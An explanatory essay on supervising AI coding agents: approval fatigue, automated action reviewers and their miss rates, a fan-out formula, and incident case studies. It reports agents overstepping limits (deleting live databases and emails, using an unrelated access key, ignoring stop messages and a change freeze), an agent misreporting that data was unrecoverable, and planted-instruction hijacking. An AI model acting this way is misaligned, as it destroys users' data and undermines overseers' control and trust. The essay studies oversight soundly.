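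A programmer can instead let the agent act without asking, watch its output and interrupt if something looks wrong. This is close to supervising a Level 2 car, where the driver has to keep watching the road, so the programmer can safely listen to a podcast but not answer email. But commands can scroll past faster than anyone can read them, and one that deletes a live database may look much like one that deletes a test copy.

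The programmer can also let the agent run within limits and review the finished work. A common limit is a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can edit files and run commands but can't, for example, reach the internet. If everything the agent can do there is easy to undo, the programmer can leave it unattended. Anthropic reports that the self-driving company Nuro has research agents work overnight with an automated check on risky actions, and that the company's engineers review the results in the morning.

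The same model can work under any of these arrangements. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision rather than an inevitable result of greater capability. They define five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer, much like the SAE scale for cars.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

The best usage data come from Anthropic's autonomy study, which measured how often Claude Code users chose full automatic approval, where the agent runs without any manual approval, and how often they interrupted the agent during a turn. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 used it in over 40%. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in around 9%.

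Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving actions to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. A new user who has just approved every command has little reason to interrupt. This is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how closely people were watching during the other 91% of turns. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing damage was not among the common reasons listed, though some of the corrections may have prevented it.

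Both trends have other possible explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have eventually changed a setting they never liked. And those who reached 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up after 20.

The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while requests for approval or confirmation made up 11%. Stopping to ask is rather like a takeover request, except that the agent can wait for the answer. It has the same weakness, in that an agent that doesn't realise it is making a mistake won't ask. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

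The study also sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, where an agent's work is probably hardest to check.

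Claude made these classifications, and manual checks showed that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. All the data come from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Software is also unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it before they release it. An experienced lawyer may not be able to relax supervision of an agent that drafts contracts in the same way.

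Anthropic concludes that governments should not require people to approve every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells the agent and gains from fewer interruptions, but there is good evidence that a person clicking "allow" all day provides little protection.

### Approval prompts and fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and the company put the figure at 97% in August 2026. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because if 97 prompts in 100 are for harmless commands, a perfectly careful reviewer would accept 97. The share of dangerous commands that users refuse is a better measure of their care.

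Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task in a practice environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers who saw that many prompts may have clicked faster from the start, so fatigue might not explain the whole drop. But fatigue fits what other companies have seen. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an article on the coding tool Cursor, that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. The Citigroup trader who overrode a list of warnings without scrolling through it did not need repeated prompts to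 skip the reading.

These testers had less reason to be careful than an engineer with access to a live customer database, because none of their own work was at risk. Anthropic also ran the comparison to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. So the 13.6% figure is better evidence that routine clicking fails than of how well a careful engineer would do.

People seem to pay more attention to some requests for approval than to others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. Many probably disliked the plan without thinking it dangerous, but they must have read enough of it to form an opinion. Asking users to approve one plan may therefore get more thought from them than asking them to approve fifty individual commands.

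Many users avoid the approval prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. It also found that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Some staff may therefore approve nothing, even where their employer's policy requires them to approve every action.

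### Letting a second agent decide

OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands inside a sandbox without asking anyone. For actions outside the sandbox, a separate agent considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely consequences, then approves or refuses.

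A refusal comes with a reason, so Codex can look for a safer way to continue. In OpenAI's internal use, it found an acceptable one more than half the time. After repeated refusals, the system stops the run.

In an example from OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, it would have stopped 720 times, or 240 times as often. OpenAI says the number of stops fell by a factor of roughly 200 across its internal use.

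Automated reviewers can refuse harmless actions, which wastes time, or approve dangerous ones. Auto-review refused 0.9% of a sample of actions that users had approved, though some of those refusals may have been right, given how carelessly people approve actions. Claude Code's auto mode, which works similarly, wrongly blocked 0.4% of real actions in an internal test. The table shows how often reviewers let dangerous actions through.

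| Reviewer | Dangerous actions in the test | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 planted commands | 86.4% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The same 1,053 commands | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent following an attacker's instructions | 0.7% |

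Only the first two rows are directly comparable. The 17% comes from real incidents, so it is more informative than a result from invented ones, but with 52 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic writes that in most of these misses the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. It also says that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who had been approving each action carefully.

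Real sessions also provide some evidence in favor of auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. In addition, a model rather than a person graded the harm.

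Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, because it approved dangerous commands in their own tests. They also do not offer it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 5.83% of attempts to hijack Codex with planted instructions succeeded with Auto-review on, compared with 19.03% with full access and no reviewer. The test covered the agent and its reviewer together, and OpenAI has since released a new version.

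Automated review is becoming normal. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, so its earlier figures on new users' approvals probably no longer describe new users. Cursor's similar reviewer, called Auto-review, is its default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

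With only three questions in 10,000 actions, the overseer stands ready to answer instead of approving each action. The programmer can do almost anything between questions, and a late answer usually only delays the work. The programmer may have forgotten what the agent was doing when a question arrives but, unlike a driver, can take ten minutes to find out. It is worse when the automated reviewer approves a dangerous action, because the programmer is then never asked about it.

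### Running several agents at once

The overseer can use the free time to start another agent. Supervising the second agent is then a side activity to supervising the first, even though both are work.

Robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can manage, which they call fan-out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, base it on two averages. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working at its best again. Then

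*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

If a coding agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, the formula gives 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5 agents per programmer. While the first agent works, the programmer spends 3 minutes on each of the other four and returns to the first just as it needs help. The result depends heavily on the kind of work. If the agent needed those 3 minutes after every 45 seconds, the formula would give 1.25, so a second agent would spend most of its time waiting. If it could work alone for 45 minutes, the result would be 16.

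Five agents would keep the programmer busy for all 15 minutes of every cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three agents would take up 60% of the programmer's time and four would take 80%, so by that standard the limit is three.

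The formula also assumes that the agents take turns. If all five call at the same moment, the first gets help immediately, but the last waits 12 minutes. Agents also have to wait when only some of the calls overlap. If the working and interaction times vary randomly around averages of 12 and 3 minutes, following the exponential distribution common in queueing theory, an agent waits an average of 3.7 minutes per call, even though the programmer is free about 20% of the time.

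An overseer's delay does no harm while an agent is paused for approval, but an agent that has misunderstood the task and is still running may build on its mistake or delete things in the meantime.

Switching between agents takes time too. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, working out what to do and giving the command. The first two take longer with more robots and more varied situations. Drivers taking over a car face a similar delay. If a programmer needs 2 extra minutes to remember what each agent is working on, the interaction time rises to 5 minutes and the fan-out falls to 3.4.

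The programmer may also fail to notice that an agent needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add the time an agent spends waiting, for any reason, to the interaction time in the formula. If each agent also waits a minute before the programmer notices it, the result is 12 ÷ 6 + 1 = 3.

They applied their version to a simulation in which one person supervised four military drones. The predicted number of drones a person could handle fell by up to 67%, mainly because people failed to notice when a drone needed them. Even when the drones were highly automated and people had to intervene only in exceptional cases, this failure to notice reduced the prediction by 36%. A reduction of that size would turn five coding agents into about three, although a person should be able to handle more if the agents announce when they need help.

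Announcements don't help with an agent that is confidently doing the wrong thing. Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by timing how long simulated robots ran before they reached their goal or got stuck. These estimates were too high, partly because users could see a robot heading for a dead end and redirected it early. A programmer with one agent on the screen can also redirect it early, but a programmer with four more agents in background windows will probably notice a dead end only after an agent has reached it.

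Crandall and colleagues also assume that one robot's performance doesn't affect another's. Two coding agents that edit the same program can break each other's work, and the formula doesn't include the attention needed to fix it.

Fan-out measures productivity, and a programmer shouldn't use it as a safety limit. An agent that works well alone for 12 minutes on average can still delete a database in the second minute. The formula gives a sensible number of agents only if limits already prevent serious damage while nobody is looking.

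### Two people who were supervising

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing* identifies Yue as director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, so she was not a naive user. OpenClaw is a general assistant, but it works much as a coding agent does, by running commands on a computer.

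Her instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was "too huge" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent had to compress its record of the conversation to make room, and her original instruction got lost. It then began clearing out old emails.

At 6:00 p.m. she asked what was going on. At 6:01 she told the agent not to do it, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on.

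Yue noticed the problem and understood it within about a minute. Almost all the delay counted in the time-budget condition came in the last step, the time to act. A ban on side activities wouldn't have helped, because she was already paying attention. She lacked a stop control within reach that worked whatever the agent was doing, like the kill function that European trading firms must have. Sending a message is a poor substitute, because the agent may keep working before it acts on the message, or may ignore it.

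Alexey Grigorev's case, from the same month, is closer to an ordinary side activity. He recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that he was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure based on a file that records what already exists. Against the agent's advice, Grigorev had added the new site to the setup that ran his live course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

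He was watching at first, so he noticed that the agent was creating far too many resources and stopped it. He found that the file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had started rebuilding everything from scratch. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it did so, he went to the old computer, packed up the Terraform folder and copied it to the new one.

Grigorev pointed the agent to the copied folder so it could compare the two sets of resources. He didn't notice that it had unpacked the folder and replaced the current file with the old one, which described the live platform. The agent said it would delete everything through Terraform because that would be "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to him, so he let it continue. It deleted the live database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups.

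Fetching the folder was useful, and few employers would think of forbidding it. But it took Grigorev's attention away during the cleanup, and he came back with an outdated idea of what the agent was working on. He then misjudged the destructive command when he had the chance to stop it. More time alone might not have helped. He needed to know which file Terraform was using, and a summary of what the command was about to delete would probably have shown him.

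Amazon found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the data about 24 hours later. He blamed himself for relying too much on the agent. He turned on protection against deletion, set up separate backups and tested daily that he could restore them. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands and now reviews every plan and runs anything destructive himself.

### When watching would not have been enough

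An agent can break an instruction that the system does not enforce. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with it. SaaStr writes in *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* that it had declared a freeze on changes and repeated this in eleven warnings in capital letters. The platform had no way to enforce the freeze, and the agent had direct access to the live data.

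The agent then wrongly claimed that nobody could recover the database, and SaaStr nearly didn't try. An overseer who arrives late and asks the agent what happened may therefore get a misleading answer. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. The first change matters more for an overseer who doesn't want to watch the agent, because it removes the most dangerous action instead of relying on a person to catch it.

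Sometimes an agent makes a mistake too quickly for anyone to stop it. In April 2026, an agent in Cursor deleted the live database and most recent backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. It took 9 seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane. The agent had been working in a test environment when it hit a login problem, found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete what it took to be test data. PocketOS didn't know that the key gave permission to delete anything.

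The deletion was a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data, and Railway asked for no confirmation. Someone watching the screen would have had only seconds to recognise the request as a mistake and stop it. An approval prompt might have helped if someone had read it.

Decrypt's *AI Agent Deletes Startup's Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says* reports that Railway's chief executive later said the company had restored the data and now delays such deletions. A delay is a simple way to give an overseer more time to step in, though car makers can't use it because they can't postpone a collision. If a deletion takes effect only after a day, an overseer who was in a meeting or asleep when the agent requested it can still cancel it the next morning.

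### Rules for overseers, and a time worth measuring

The published rules for coding agents mostly cover what the agent may do. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI itself lets everyday actions go ahead inside a bounded environment and stops riskier ones for review. Employers can also control how staff use an agent. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and administrators of Claude Code can disable the mode. These settings determine when the agent needs a person, but not what that person may do in the meantime.

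Anthropic comes closest to giving the overseer a duty when it recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. But it doesn't restrict running other agents during the review or limit how many prompts a person may answer in a row. Its own tests suggest that such a limit would be useful. If refusals of dangerous commands fall from 17% to 5% within a session, an employer could reserve manual approval for a few serious actions a day and have the reviewer take a break or hand over to a colleague before the fiftieth prompt.

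The main studies of coding agents don't measure takeover time either, meaning how long people take to notice that a running agent has gone wrong and stop it. Anthropic's tester experiment recorded whether people refused a dangerous command, and its autonomy study counted how often people interrupted. Yue's messages give one rough figure, more than two minutes, for a person who was already watching.

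Researchers could measure takeover time much as they do with drivers. Participants would supervise an agent on a realistic project for an hour or more while reading, attending a video call or managing three other agents. At an unpredictable moment, the agent would start a harmless imitation of a destructive job. The researchers would time the agent from the start of this job until it stopped, because pressing a button or sending a message may not stop it at once. They would also count the steps it completed before stopping, and report results for the slowest participants as well as the average.

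The answer would differ between tools, and a good stop button might matter more than what the overseer is doing. But the answer would give an employer some basis for deciding whether someone can supervise an agent from a meeting. If the slowest people need four minutes to stop an agent that can do irreversible damage in nine seconds, the main problem is how quickly the agent can do damage, rather than the meeting.
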